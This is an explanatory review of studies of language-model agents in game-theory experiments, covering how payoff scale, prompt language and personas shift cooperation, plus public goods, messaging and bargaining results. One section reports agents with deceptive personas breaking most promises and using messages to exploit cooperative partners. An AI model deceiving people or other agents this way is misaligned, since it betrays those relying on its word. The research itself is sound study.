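| 0.1 | 37.9 | 54.0 | 69.4 | 49.4 | 44.0 | 50.9 |
| 0.25 | 37.1 | 64.4 | 87.2 | 45.5 | 81.5 | 63.1 |
| 0.5 | 42.7 | 59.8 | 80.0 | 43.2 | 63.0 | 57.7 |
| 1 | 45.2 | 57.6 | 77.4 | 41.6 | 80.9 | 60.5 |
| 2 | 44.4 | 63.7 | 71.0 | 42.7 | 91.0 | 62.6 |
| 5 | 42.4 | 68.0 | 69.7 | 41.9 | 85.5 | 61.5 |
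| 10 | 43.5 | 63.3 | 75.4 | 42.2 | 87.7 | 62.4 |
| 100 | 40.7 | 66.3 | 73.4 | 39.9 | 65.4 | 57.1 |
| 1,000 | 40.1 | 65.3 | 68.2 | 41.1 | 86.5 | 60.2 |
| **Range** | **8.1** | **24.3** | **19.0** | **9.5** | **63.6** | **15.4** |

Claude's range of 8.1 points is the smallest of the five, and Grok's range of 63.6 points is by far the largest. Grok is the least cooperative model at scale 0.01 and the most cooperative at scale 1, so ranking the models at a single scale would miss this change.

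The range would be above zero even if the scale had no effect, because ten averages of a random process will differ by chance. Han and colleagues therefore shuffled the scale labels thousands of times and checked how often the shuffled data gave a range as large as the real one. This happened about twice in a thousand shuffles for Claude and less often for the other models. They also reran Gemini 3.5 at four of the scales, and its cooperation rates were within 4 points of those in the first run.

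The changes are uneven. Grok's cooperation almost doubles between scales 0.1 and 0.25, drops by 18 points at 0.5, recovers at 1 and dips again at 100. If the models were treating bigger numbers as higher stakes, the trend would probably be steadier.

Averaging the models hides much of this. From the smallest scale to the largest, GPT's cooperation rises by about 21 points and Gemini's falls by 11, so these changes partly cancel in the average. The five models' ranges have a mean of 24.9 points, but the averaged curve has a range of only 15.4. The curves are negatively correlated in six of the ten pairs of models. Running more games would make the average more precise, but it would not make it a better description of any one model.

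The same group first tried rescaling in *Understanding LLM Agent Behaviours via Game Theory* (2025), using three older models, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Mistral Large, at scales 0.1, 1 and 10. An early draft of Han and colleagues' paper used the same models and scales, and concluded that higher stakes make language models more cooperative. The newer data don't support that as a general rule, since Qwen and Gemini were, if anything, less cooperative at the larger scales. Much of the rise in the average came from Grok. When Han and colleagues left Grok out of an analysis of average cooperation rates, scale accounted for under 1 per cent of the variance and its overall effect was no longer significant, although a more sensitive test on individual games still detected it.

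Much of the effect appears in round 1, when agents have seen only the instructions and the penalties, so the scale must affect them directly through the prompt. Grok's cooperation in that round varied by 76 points across the scales. For every model except Qwen, the range was larger in round 1 than in the later rounds. Part of that difference is due to chance, because the round-1 figures are based on fewer decisions.

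### Languages and a faulty instruction

The next table shows cooperation at scale 1 in per cent, followed in brackets by the range across all ten scales in percentage points.

| Model | English | French | Vietnamese | Chinese | Arabic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | 44 (13.6) | 37 (31.4) | 26 (13.0) | 69 (24.5) | 51 (24.9) |
| GPT | 86 (44.9) | 55 (22.6) | 50 (28.9) | 49 (41.4) | 47 (36.0) |
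| Gemini 3.5 | 74 (41.2) | 78 (31.7) | 81 (31.4) | 70 (16.2) | 83 (24.2) |
| Qwen | 42 (15.5) | 37 (8.3) | 45 (15.0) | 43 (8.4) | 40 (12.4) |
| Grok | 88 (85.5) | 80 (53.6) | 99 (74.0) | 54 (38.1) | 84 (78.6) |

The effect of language depends on the model, and no language makes all the models cooperative. Claude cooperated most in Chinese, the language in which Grok cooperated least. Han and colleagues estimated that the model alone explains 45.4 per cent of the variation between average cooperation rates, language alone explains 1.5 per cent, and the interaction between the two explains a further 17.0 per cent. The order of the languages also depends on the payoff scale. At scale 0.01, GPT cooperated 75 per cent of the time in French and 45 per cent in English, but at scale 1 it cooperated 55 per cent of the time in French and 86 per cent in English.

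The faulty templates mentioned in the previous section are also a problem for the Arabic and Chinese results, because they list penalties but ask the agent to maximise a reward. An agent could ignore the contradiction and keep its penalties low. But if it follows the instruction literally and treats the numbers as rewards, option B, which the researchers count as cooperation, earns more than option A whatever the other player does. B earns 10 and A earns 6 if the other player chooses A, while B earns 2 and A earns 0 if the other player chooses B. Yet both players would do better if both chose A, which earns them 6 each, than if both chose B, which earns them 2 each. This is still a prisoner's dilemma, but the two options have swapped roles, so the software would record a selfish choice as cooperation and a cooperative choice as defection.

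Rewards and penalties are easy to confuse here. *Understanding LLM Agent Behaviours via Game Theory* describes the same numbers as a temptation of 10 and a reward of 6 for joint cooperation. That is correct only if the numbers are rewards, but the paper also calls Option A defection, which is correct only if they are penalties.

It is unknown how often agents took the instruction literally. At scale 1, Claude cooperated most in Chinese and Arabic, while GPT cooperated least in those two languages, so the mistake did not affect both models in the same way.

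It does weaken several earlier claims about language. Buscemi and colleagues, whose software supplied the templates, found high and widely varying penalties in Arabic and suggested that the models had trouble with the game for linguistic or cultural reasons. A simpler explanation may be that the Arabic instructions contradicted themselves. The same problem could explain their high penalties in Chinese, and it casts doubt on any score that averages over all five languages, including the cross-language inconsistency scores. Comparisons among English, French and Vietnamese don't have this problem, so the finding that penalties were generally lower in English than in French or Vietnamese still stands.

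The early draft of Han and colleagues' paper is a clearer case. It reported that agents played without regard to what the other player did in about 60 per cent of games in Arabic and Chinese, against 50 to 53 per cent in the other languages, and it attributed the difference to "linguistic-cultural priming". The draft probably used the same templates, in which case Arabic and Chinese were also the two languages with the faulty instruction. The accepted version no longer offers a cultural explanation.

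The main result still holds, because the wording within each language is the same at every scale. Some effects of language also hold. For example, Claude cooperated less in Vietnamese than in English at all ten scales, and neither of those templates has the error. Translation could still explain these effects, since two correct templates can differ in tone or emphasis.

### Personas that work backwards

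Agents described in the prompt as cooperative should cooperate more than those described as selfish. The table gives the difference in percentage points, and a minus sign means the selfish agents cooperated more.

| Scale | Claude | GPT | Gemini 3.5 | Qwen | Grok | Gemini 3.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | −21.1 | −17.2 | −33.5 | −90.1 | −45.4 | +55.2 |
| 0.1 | −23.2 | −9.8 | −57.8 | −92.2 | −42.8 | +60.2 |
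| 0.25 | +20.6 | +1.5 | +12.2 | −81.1 | −26.3 | +64.0 |
| 0.5 | +20.0 | −2.6 | +23.4 | −76.8 | −48.4 | +67.0 |
| 1 | +17.9 | −5.3 | +24.1 | −70.2 | −32.3 | +69.3 |
| 2 | +26.1 | +3.2 | +25.8 | −63.5 | −16.7 | +68.1 |
| 5 | +27.7 | +4.1 | +31.3 | −69.0 | −23.5 | +70.7 |
| 10 | +15.8 | +5.5 | +20.3 | −60.2 | −20.6 | +69.6 |
| 100 | +16.8 | −1.7 | +19.3 | −65.7 | −51.5 | +65.9 |
| 1,000 | +21.1 | +10.0 | +23.0 | −56.6 | −23.4 | +69.2 |

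At every scale, Qwen and Grok cooperated less with a "cooperative" persona than with a "selfish" one. Over all scales, Qwen's "cooperative" agents cooperated 7.2 per cent of the time and its "selfish" agents 79.8 per cent. Claude and Gemini 3.5 followed the persona at scales of 0.25 and above but reversed it at 0.01 and 0.1, where no penalty in the prompt is larger than 1. GPT's personas changed its cooperation rate by 10 percentage points or less at every scale except the smallest. Only Gemini 3.1 responded strongly and in the expected direction at every scale, so even two models from the same company can react to the same adjective in opposite ways.

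Qwen's overall cooperation rate of 43.5 per cent is therefore close to the midpoint between two opposite kinds of behaviour and describes neither. Agents running on Qwen or Grok made the same choice in all ten rounds about 60 per cent of the time, compared with 8.6 per cent for Claude.

Han and colleagues suggest that the prison story is ambiguous, because a "cooperative" prisoner might be one who helps a partner in crime or one who helps the interrogators. Alternatively, some models may treat the penalties as rewards even when the instruction is correct. This would swap the two options, so a model that followed its persona would appear to reverse it.

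The faulty templates explain at most part of the pattern. At scale 0.1, Qwen's difference averaged −92.2 points over five languages. Even if it were −100 in both Arabic and Chinese, the two affected languages, it would have to average −87 in the other three. The same calculation gives −30 for Gemini 3.5 at that scale, so its reversal must also occur outside Arabic and Chinese. Claude's reversal is small enough that those two languages could account for all of it. But the faulty wording is the same at every scale, so it can't by itself explain why Claude's personas worked normally from 0.25 upwards.

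Researchers often use personas to vary the members of a simulated population. With Qwen, a population meant to contain mostly cooperative people would mostly defect. With Grok, members given cooperative personas would cooperate less than those given selfish ones. With Claude or Gemini 3.5, the outcome would depend on the units of the payoffs.

### Following one's own last move

Tit-for-tat and grim trigger, two of the rules people use most in repeated dilemmas, both respond to what the other player does. Han and colleagues measured how far the agents did the same. For each model they calculated how often an agent cooperated after each of the four possible outcomes of the previous round. Let *p*(CD) be the cooperation rate after a round in which the agent cooperated and its partner defected, and define *p*(CC), *p*(DC) and *p*(DD) in the same way. Two of their measures are then:

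- *Reciprocity* = [*p*(CC) + *p*(DC) − *p*(CD) − *p*(DD)] / 2, the effect of the partner's last move.
- *Persistence* = [*p*(CC) + *p*(CD) − *p*(DC) − *p*(DD)] / 2, the effect of the agent's own last move.

A tit-for-tat player cooperates after CC and DC and defects after CD and DD, which gives a reciprocity of 1 and a persistence of 0. The agents scored as follows:

| Model | Reciprocity | Persistence |
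|---|---|---|
| Claude | 0.24 | 0.29 |
| GPT | 0.14 | 0.28 |
| Gemini 3.5 | 0.17 | 0.57 |
| Qwen | −0.10 | 0.75 |
| Grok | 0.19 | 0.69 |

In all five models, the agent's own last move predicted its next move better than the partner's last move did, though only narrowly for Claude. The partner's move had some influence in every model, but Qwen agents were slightly less likely to cooperate after the partner had cooperated.

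Persistence can be high even when agents ignore their previous moves, because the scores pool agents with different personas. Suppose a model's selfish agents always cooperated and its cooperative agents always defected, which slightly exaggerates what Qwen does. No agent would be responding to the history, but each would always repeat its previous move, so persistence in the pooled data would be 1. High scores for Qwen and Grok may therefore mostly reflect agents that settled on one choice at the start. Calculating the scores separately for each persona would show how much persistence remains.

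Ten rounds are also too few to identify an agent's decision rule with much confidence, especially when both players cooperate throughout. Han and colleagues trained a classifier to match each agent's choices to the most similar of four rules. About 95 per cent of the cases it labelled tit-for-tat, and 97 per cent of those it labelled win-stay-lose-shift, did not exactly fit any of the four.

### How people respond to larger stakes

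In most human experiments, larger stakes change behaviour only a little. Kocher, Martinsson and Visser, in *Does stake size matter for cooperation and punishment?*, raised the stakes in a public goods game and found no significant change in contributions or punishment. Dal Bó and Fréchette found much the same for first-round cooperation in their pooled data on repeated dilemmas. Television game shows resemble a one-shot dilemma with much more money at stake, and the evidence from them is mixed. Polachek, Romano and Tonguc (2024), in *Homo-Silicus*, describe one analysis of the American show *Friend or Foe?* that found no important effect of stakes, and two of the British show *Golden Balls* that found people cooperated less when more money was at stake.

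Stakes affect choices more when the same person plays for several different amounts. In *Moral Bargain Hunters Purchase Moral Righteousness When it is Cheap* (2016), Yamagishi and colleagues ran three prisoner's dilemma experiments with 479 residents of suburban Tokyo and 162 students. The students played 30 one-shot games for 100, 200 or 400 yen without learning the results. Participants in the experiments cooperated more when the stakes were lower. The guilty player in the earlier example would do the same, because doing the right thing costs less when the stakes are small.

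GPT and Grok cooperated more at large scales than at the smallest ones, the opposite of the human tendency. Qwen's slight decline looks more human. But each agent saw only one scale, so the closest human comparison is with experiments in which each person sees only one stake, and the effects are weakest in those experiments. Much of the change in the models' behaviour occurred at scales of 1 and below, where the penalties were at most 10 points and nobody would pay or receive anything. People seem unlikely to change their behaviour as Grok did when a penalty went from 0.2 to 0.5 points.

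These comparisons are indirect, since nobody played Han and colleagues' game for real money. Polachek and colleagues compared models with humans directly by giving GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Gemini 1.0 Pro the same task as the Yamagishi students. For each model, 400 simulated students decided at each of the three stakes whether to keep a sum of money or give the other player double. None of the models reproduced the human pattern. GPT-3.5 and Gemini cooperated slightly more at 400 yen than at 100, and GPT-4 cooperated at the same low rate at all three stakes.

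The order of the games affected the models' choices more than the stakes did. All three models cooperated most in the first game they saw and least in the third, whatever the stakes. If the researchers had used only increasing stakes, the models would have seemed to cooperate less as the stakes rose, as the students did. With only decreasing stakes, the models would have seemed to cooperate more as the stakes rose. The models are several generations old, but the example shows how an agent can match a human result for an unrelated reason.

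### Four possible causes

Han and colleagues offer four explanations for the effect of scale, and more than one could be true.

The story, the persona and the instruction about the goal stay the same when the penalties change, so smaller penalties might influence the choices less relative to this fixed text. That would explain why Qwen's reversed personas had their largest effect at the two smallest scales. It fits Claude and Gemini 3.5 less well, because the persona's effect changed direction at tiny scales instead of growing as this explanation predicts. Removing the story or the persona while keeping the penalties would test the idea.

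The models may also process small fractions differently. A language model breaks text into short pieces called tokens, and it splits 0.02 differently from 2. Payoffs below 1 are also rare in descriptions of rewards. This could explain why the changes were concentrated at small scales, but the one available test suggests that number format is not the main cause. Writing the penalties with three decimal places instead of two changed Gemini 3.5's cooperation by about 1 point, whereas raising the scale from 0.1 to 1 in the three-decimal format changed it by nearly 10. The test covered only one model and one kind of formatting, and writing the numbers as words would be a stronger test.

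A third explanation is that companies train their models differently after the initial stage of learning from text, for example when teaching them to follow instructions. Qwen's and Grok's reversed personas suggest such a difference. Researchers could compare versions of a model from before and after this later training if its files are public.

Finally, the models may have learned from human writing that big numbers are a sign of important matters. If so, they have learned a distorted version of how people respond to stakes, since their choices change more than people's usually do, in different directions in different models, and even at trivially small amounts. Han and colleagues propose a version of the game with no numbers, where the prompt only ranks the outcomes from best to worst for each player. If a model cooperated at a different rate in that version than at any of the ten scales,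 the presence of numbers would itself be affecting its choices.

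## Three-player public goods and messages between agents

The agents in the previous two experiments played in pairs and could not talk to each other. Two 2025 papers from the same research group each removed one of these limits. *Understanding LLM Agent Behaviours via Game Theory* (Huynh and colleagues) added a public goods game for three players. *Strategic Communication and Language Bias in Multi-Agent LLM Coordination* (Buscemi and colleagues) let two players exchange messages before choosing. Both used the FAIRGAME software, and neither had human participants.

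### A public goods game for three

In each round, every agent either contributes 10 points to a shared pool or contributes nothing. The software multiplies the pool by a factor *r* and divides it equally among the three agents. If *k* of them contribute, agent *i* earns

π*ᵢ* = (*r* × 10*k*) / 3 − 10*sᵢ*

where *sᵢ* is 1 if the agent contributed and 0 if it did not. A contribution costs 10 points and returns 10*r*/3 to the agent that made it, so free-riding pays whenever *r* is below 3. All three multipliers in the experiment were below 3.

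| Multiplier | Agent's return on its own 10 points | Net cost of contributing | Net gain per agent if all contribute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 3.67 | 6.33 | 1 |
| 2.0 | 6.67 | 3.33 | 10 |
| 2.9 | 9.67 | 0.33 | 19 |

Suppose the multiplier is 2.0 and two agents contribute while the third free-rides. The pool of 20 becomes 40, and each agent receives 13.33. The contributors are left with 3.33 each and the free-rider with 13.33. If all three had contributed, each would have earned 10, so free-riding earned the third agent 3.33 more points and left each of the others with 6.67 fewer. With a multiplier of 2.9, free-riding earns an agent a third of a point more and leaves each of the others with 9.67 fewer.

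Claude 3.5 Haiku, Mistral Large and GPT-4o played the game in English and Vietnamese. The agents knew that it would last ten rounds. The English prompt calls the situation a "public goods game", which makes it easy to recognise. It also instructs each agent to maximise its personal payoff, which conflicts with a cooperative persona. It includes three worked examples, in which everyone contributes, only the agent contributes, or nobody does, but none in which the agent free-rides on the others.

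### Multiplier, language and persona

Agents contributed more at higher multipliers, in both languages and in most rounds. A higher multiplier reduces what a player loses by contributing and increases what the others gain, so a player who cares at all about the group has more reason to contribute. Purely self-interested players who know when the game ends would contribute nothing at any of the three multipliers.

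Contribution rates began at roughly 40 to 60 per cent and then fell. In English they tended to start higher and fall smoothly, while in Vietnamese they often dropped steeply in the first few rounds and ended lower. The difference between languages reached 29 percentage points among agents with a cooperative persona. GPT-4o showed the largest difference. Mistral showed almost none, which contradicts the paper's conclusion that English produced substantially more cooperation in all models.

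These curves average very few games. Huynh and colleagues planned ten runs per condition, but the published averages cover ten for Mistral, eight for Claude and six for GPT-4o. Agents in the same game react to each other, so six games are closer to six observations than to eighteen. If average cooperation varied between games with a standard deviation of 30 points, the difference between two sets of six games would have a standard error of about 17 points, and a gap of 29 points could easily be chance. If the comparison pools all three multipliers, the standard error falls to about 10 points and the gap is more convincing. Huynh and colleagues don't report a test of the gap, and they print only the English template, so readers can't check the Vietnamese wording.

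With a selfish persona, Claude contributed about 2 per cent of the time, Mistral about 1 per cent and GPT-4o never. Huynh and colleagues take this as evidence that Claude has a "prosocial bias" that partly resists instructions. But 2 per cent of the 240 decisions in eight games is only about five contributions, which could all have come from a single agent that contributed in half its rounds. The more important result is that all three models almost completely stopped contributing when given this persona.

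That is the expected effect of a selfish persona, whereas Qwen and Grok cooperated more when given one in the rescaled dilemma. "Selfish" is less ambiguous in the public goods game because there is no prison story and the actions are described plainly (contribute to the pool or keep your resources). But the models also differ, and nobody has run the same models on both games to find out which difference matters.

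### A decline like the human one?

People also start by contributing about half and then contribute less. Burton-Chellew and Guérin (2022) tested why in *Self-interested learning is more important than fair-minded conditional cooperation ...*, with 616 participants in Switzerland. Groups of four played nine rounds with a multiplier of 1.6. Contributions fell from 49 to 18 per cent among participants who saw only their own earnings after each round, and from 47 to 29 per cent among those who saw only what their groupmates had contributed.

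Contributions declined significantly faster when players saw their own earnings as well as the others' contributions. Burton-Chellew and Guérin conclude that many people are confused at first and learn from their earnings that contributing does not pay. A common explanation for the decline is instead that people are willing to cooperate if others do, and stop when others let them down. If so, seeing their earnings should make no difference, because players who understand the game can work them out from the contributions. In a separate round with computerised groupmates, where a contribution helped nobody, 82 per cent of participants still contributed something.

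The agents' contributions fall in a similar way, but possibly for a different reason. If the averages include both personas, as they seem to, a starting rate near 50 per cent could come from cooperative agents that nearly always contribute and selfish agents that never do. The average would then fall as cooperative agents stopped contributing in response to selfish partners. Plotting the groups without selfish agents separately would show whether the decline depends on selfish agents. The human game also let people contribute any part of their 20 points, while the agents had to contribute everything or nothing.

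Other experiments suggest that the decline is not typical of language models. In the working draft *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games*, Teo (2026) had Qwen 2.5 models of six sizes play a ten-round game with the same rules as a published experiment on 96 people in St. Gallen. The people's contributions fell, but the models' stayed flat or rose at every size. The agents did not defect in the last round, even when the prompt pointed it out. Bin Tareaf found something similar. Of eleven models, seven contributed more at the end of the game than at the start, three contributed the same amount and one contributed less.

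Bin Tareaf also ran two simple programs in the same game. One matched its contributions to those of others, and its contributions fell from 48 to 7 per cent of the endowment, much like people's. The other repeated choices that had paid well, and its contributions fell by only 3 points. These results fit the disappointed-cooperator explanation better than Burton-Chellew and Guérin's, although a different learning program might have declined faster. A human-like decline is therefore weak evidence that an agent has the same reasons as people for contributing less.

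### Giving the agents' strategies a name

Huynh and colleagues also tried to identify the agents' decision rules, using the two-player dilemma rather than the public goods game. The results therefore don't show how agents behave in groups.

They generated artificial games from four rules (always cooperate, always defect, tit-for-tat and win-stay-lose-shift), some with 5 per cent of moves changed at random. They coded each move with the outcome of the previous round, so that one code, for example, stands for defecting after cooperating with a defector. They then trained several classifiers to identify the rule behind a sequence of moves. The best, a neural network that reads the moves in order, was right about 94 per cent of the time on the games with random changes. They applied this network to the language models' games and kept only the labels to which it gave a probability above 90 per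 cent. In a separate check, they counted any game that fitted several rules under each one.

These are the shares they report, in per cent:

| Model | Always cooperate | Tit-for-tat | Win-stay-lose-shift | Always defect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 31.7 | Not stated | 29.6 | Not stated |
| Llama 3.1 405B | Not stated | Not stated | 46.5 | Not stated |
| Mistral Large | 26.1 | 29.9 | 24.3 | 19.7 |
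| GPT-4o | 26.4 | 29.3 (by subtraction) | 34.1 | 10.2 |

The double counting makes these shares hard to interpret. Suppose 40 games pass the filter, 30 in which both agents always cooperate and 10 in which both always defect. Each cooperative game fits three of the four rules, so the shares are 30 per cent for each of those three and 10 per cent for always defect. That is close to GPT-4o's profile, even though no agent in the example reacted to its partner.

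High accuracy on artificial games shows only that the classifier can tell the four rules apart when a player is using one of them. It has no label for grim trigger, which is common among people, or for a rule that nobody has named. Noise also reduces accuracy: the classifier that Han and colleagues trained later was right 98.5 per cent of the time on artificial games with little or no noise, but only 81 per cent when a fifth of the moves were random.

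The paper also describes the labels inconsistently. In the table, which gives shares for the first agent in each pair, always defect is the least common label for Mistral and GPT-4o, but the appendix reports that first agents mostly played always defect. The conclusion describes Llama as frequently defaulting to always defect, although nearly half its labels were win-stay-lose-shift.

### Why the Arabic result does not show cultural priming

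Agents playing in Arabic received the most always-defect labels and the fewest always-cooperate ones. Huynh and colleagues attribute such differences to "linguistic-cultural priming", the idea that a language carries the norms of the people who write in it. But the games probably used FAIRGAME's Arabic template, with its contradictory instruction. An agent that took the instruction literally and tried to cooperate would choose Option A every time, and the classifier would label it always-defect.

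The Chinese template has the same error, but models were relatively cooperative in Chinese, so the error can't explain the whole pattern. Models may have handled the contradiction differently in the two languages, and there is no simple way to correct for it afterwards. Results for the other languages are also inconsistent. Vietnamese ranks second for always defect in the main text, but in the appendix English has the most always-defect labels and Vietnamese has the most always-cooperate labels.

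The paper also confusingly labels penalties as payoffs. It codes Option A as defection, which is correct for penalties, so the strategy labels are probably the right way round in languages with a sound template. If the coding were wrong, the always-cooperate and always-defect labels would be swapped.

### What changed when agents could send messages

In the communication study by Buscemi and colleagues, each agent wrote one message per round before choosing, and could draw on the rules, the history and any earlier messages. The software then added both agents' messages to the prompts for that round's choice. The messages were *cheap talk*, meaning that they did not directly affect payoffs or bind anyone to a choice.

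GPT-4o and Llama 4 Maverick played in English, Arabic and Vietnamese in July 2025. They played FAIRGAME's three versions of the dilemma for one or ten rounds, with cooperative and selfish personas, and with the number of rounds known or unknown. Half of these 4,320 games included messages, 23,760 in total. The agents also played the Battle of the Sexes, in which both players want to choose the same option but each prefers a different one.

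In the dilemma, the effect of messages on penalties depended on the model and the language:

| Model | English | Arabic | Vietnamese |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick | Lower in most settings | Lower | Higher |
| GPT-4o | Slightly higher | Slightly higher | Slightly higher |

Buscemi and colleagues conclude that communication fosters cooperation in the dilemma, but it lowered penalties in only two of these six combinations. For Llama, the language in which messages did harm also had the lowest penalties overall, so there was less room for improvement. Llama's choices were steadier over ten rounds with messages, whereas without them it defected more after the first round. GPT-4o defected more and more with or without messages.

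Messages made coordination worse in the Battle of the Sexes. GPT-4o went from almost complete mismatch to moderate agreement over ten rounds without messages, but with them it improved only slightly and matched less often overall. Llama improved a little without messages and got slightly worse with them, although its rewards in Vietnamese were at least as high with messages. The confidence intervals were wide because there were only a third as many games as in the dilemma.

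This is surprising, because an agent that believes the announcement "I will choose A" does best by choosing A too. But one message each may not be enough. If both agents announce their own favourite, neither knows who will give way, and if both do, they still mismatch. Reading the messages alongside the choices would show whether this happened.

Buscemi and colleagues measured the length of the messages and counted common words. In ten-round dilemmas played in English, Llama wrote longer messages when it knew the number of rounds (683 characters, up from 651), while GPT-4o wrote shorter ones (496, down from 521). The researchers interpret Llama's longer messages as a sign of planning, but length is weak evidence of what an agent promised or whether it kept its word.

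### Promises kept and broken

Two experiments from late 2026 looked at what agents did after sending messages. In *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents*, Lorè, Zhu and Heydari (2026) ran 19,200 ten-round games with four small open models. Agents changed their action between consecutive rounds 63.8 per cent of the time without messages, but only 18.9 per cent of the time when each player sent one sentence before every choice. With messages, both players also chose the mutually beneficial action more often.

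Most of the change came from two models, Qwen 2.5 and Granite 3.3, which had switched in more than 90 per cent of cases without messages. They alternated even in a game where one action was better for everybody whatever the other player did. Switching fell by 83 percentage points in Qwen but only 8 in Falcon 3. Messages may have helped Qwen and Granite mainly by reducing this odd switching, which people would be unlikely to do.

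Tirapongprasert, Das and Dube (2026), in *Multi-Level Analysis of Communication in Multi-Agent LLM Games*, compared messages with actions in a 30-round dilemma. Each agent ran on Google's Gemma 3 12B with a neutral, benevolent or deceptive persona, and the software reversed one move in ten at random. Neutral and benevolent agents almost always did what they had promised, while deceptive agents broke 84 per cent of their promises to cooperate. Messages also helped neutral agents recover from accidents. Their chance of returning to cooperation after both had defected rose from 9 to 22 per cent.

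In a four-player game, messages helped the deceiver. Agents chose between harvesting apples for themselves and cleaning, which earned nothing but kept the shared resource productive. These are the average payoffs per round when one deceptive agent joined three benevolent ones:

| | Deceptive agent | Each benevolent agent |
|---|---|---|
| Without messages | 3.76 | 2.14 |
| With messages | 7.13 | 1.38 |

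An agent that has been cheated in a two-player dilemma can stop cooperating with the cheat. In the group game, an agent can't withhold the benefit of cleaning from one member, so if it stops cleaning, it also hurts the two agents that kept their promises.

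## Bargaining in English and in Indian languages

The studies described so far changed the language by translating the rules, which can change the game by accident, as the contradictory Arabic and Chinese templates show. In *The Language of Bargaining*, Sinha, Kumar and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem by keeping the rules in English and telling the agents which language to bargain in. They ran 4,320 games in English, Gujarati, Hindi and Punjabi, without human players.

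### One set of rules, four languages

The agents ran on GPT-4o, GPT-3.5 Turbo, Claude 3 Haiku and Claude 3.5 Haiku, all of which newer models have since replaced. Every game paired two different models, so this was not self-play. Each model took the role of player 1 against each of the other three:

4 models × 3 opponents × 4 languages × 3 games × 30 repeats = 4,320

The temperature was 0.7 throughout. The three games were:

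- *Ultimatum game*: player 1 is the proposer, with 100 units to divide. Games lasted two or three rounds on average, so this version allowed some haggling, unlike the standard one.
- *Buy-sell game*: a seller with a minimum price bargains with a buyer who has a maximum price. The gap between the two prices was 20 units.
- *Resource exchange*: each agent holds two resources, for example 25 of X and 5 of Y, and can trade them.

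The prompt set the language with the line "You speak and bargain only in [language]. Negotiate accordingly." The English prompt had no such line, so an agent bargaining in Punjabi differed from one bargaining in English both in its language and in having an instruction about how to bargain. An English condition with the same line would have separated the two effects.

According to a language-identification program, 90 to 98 per cent of the agents' turns were in the assigned language. The agents also gave a short reason for each move. GPT-4o consistently wrote its reasons in the assigned language, while the other models often used English.

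### Results in the three games

An asterisk marks a statistically significant difference from English.

| | English | Gujarati | Hindi | Punjabi |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Ultimatum** | | | | |
| Acceptance rate | 93.1% | 84.4%* | 88.3% | 86.7%* |
| First offer, out of 100 | 43.3 | 43.2 | 45.1 | 38.0* |
| Rounds | 2.55 | 3.10* | 3.04* | 3.14* |
| **Buy-sell** | | | | |
| Acceptance rate | 97.1% | 98.8% | 100% | 99.4% |
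| Seller's gain, out of 20 | 7.1 | 7.9 | 8.2 | 8.2 |
| Rounds | 3.09 | 3.31 | 3.04 | 3.42* |
| **Resource exchange** | | | | |
| Acceptance rate | 90.8% | 90.4% | 91.5% | 92.4% |
| Units traded | 16.1 | 18.8* | 18.7* | 18.6* |
| Rounds | 3.10 | 3.28 | 3.27 | 3.15 |

Sinha and colleagues compared rates with z-tests. They compared offers, rounds and trade volumes with Mann-Whitney tests, which use the ranks of the values instead of their averages. Because some results will look significant by chance when many tests are run, they corrected for the number of comparisons. They did not test acceptance in the buy-sell game, where almost every recorded game ended in a deal.

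The effects of language depend on the game. Agents bargaining in Gujarati and Punjabi accepted fewer proposals in the ultimatum game, but not in the other two games. In the ultimatum game, negotiations were also about half a round longer in all three Indian languages. In the buy-sell game they were significantly longer only in Punjabi, and in the resource exchange game they were not significantly longer in any of the three.

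The ultimatum acceptance rate is easy to misread. If every game either paid out all 100 units or left both players with nothing, the average payoffs show how often each happened. In English, player 1 averaged 62.09 units and player 2 averaged 36.25, a total of 98.34, so about 354 of the 360 games paid out. But the acceptance rate of 93.1 per cent corresponds to only 335 games. The same calculation for all four languages gives:

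| | English | Gujarati | Hindi | Punjabi |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Games not counted as accepted | 25 | 56 | 42 | 48 |
| Games in which both got nothing | 6 | 22 | 13 | 12 |

In some games, players therefore received a payoff even though the game did not count as accepted. Player 1 may have accepted a counter-offer, but the acceptance rate counts only player 2's acceptances. Or the talks may have ended without a decision while player 1 still held the units. So the acceptance rate can fall without an equal rise in failed bargains. Failures were clearly more common in Gujarati than in English, but the difference between Punjabi and English (12 failed games against 6) could be due to chance.

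Missing games complicate the buy-sell results. Each language should have had 360 games, but the acceptance rates cover 350 in English, 325 in Gujarati, 319 in Hindi and 308 in Punjabi. If the missing games were failed negotiations, the acceptance rates would be 94 per cent in English, 89 in Gujarati and Hindi, and 85 in Punjabi, which would reverse the apparent advantage of the Indian languages. They may equally have been technical failures, but in that case the software failed more often in the Indian languages.

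In resource exchange, the agents traded about 16 per cent more in the Indian languages without creating any more value. Sinha and colleagues measured an agent's payoff by adding up all its units, so swapping X for Y cannot increase the total, and the two agents' average payoffs sum to 60 in every language. They describe the larger trades as "richer exploration" in a cooperative setting, but a good trade in a cooperative bargain leaves both sides better off, which is impossible when the total is fixed.

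### Differences between models

*The Language of Bargaining* reports that the link between language and outcomes persists across models, but its significance tests pool all twelve pairings, so they can't show whether each model changed in the same direction.

The buy-sell game suggests that the direction of the language effect depended on the model. Selling in English, GPT-4o gained between 19.1 and 20.0 units depending on its opponent, almost the whole surplus. In Gujarati, it gained 13.3 to 16.5. GPT-3.5 gained 0.2 to 0.9 units as a seller in English but lost 0.4 to 2.0 in Gujarati. Yet the average seller gained more in Gujarati than in English, so the two Claude models, taken together, must have gained more as sellers in Gujarati.

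The choice of model also affected sellers' gains much more than the choice of language did. The gains of GPT-4o and GPT-3.5 as English-speaking sellers differed by nearly 20 units, while the average seller's gain varied by only 1.1 units across the four languages.

### Changing the instruction

Sinha and colleagues repeated the ultimatum game with three other versions of the language instruction. Two were English rewordings, and the third was in the target language and its own script. The table shows differences from the English condition of the same run, in percentage points for acceptance and in units for offers. Asterisks again mark significant differences.

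| | Original | Rewording 1 | Rewording 2 | Native script |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acceptance, Gujarati | −8.6* | −15.0* | −20.0* | −16.7* |
| Acceptance, Hindi | −4.7 | −5.8 | −4.2 | −8.2* |
| Acceptance, Punjabi | −6.4* | −23.3* | −17.5* | −23.1* |
| First offer, Punjabi | −5.4* | −4.1 | −3.9* | −1.6 |
| Rounds, Gujarati | +0.55* | +0.19 | +0.42* | −0.36* |
| Rounds, Hindi | +0.49* | +0.08 | +0.15 | −0.30* |
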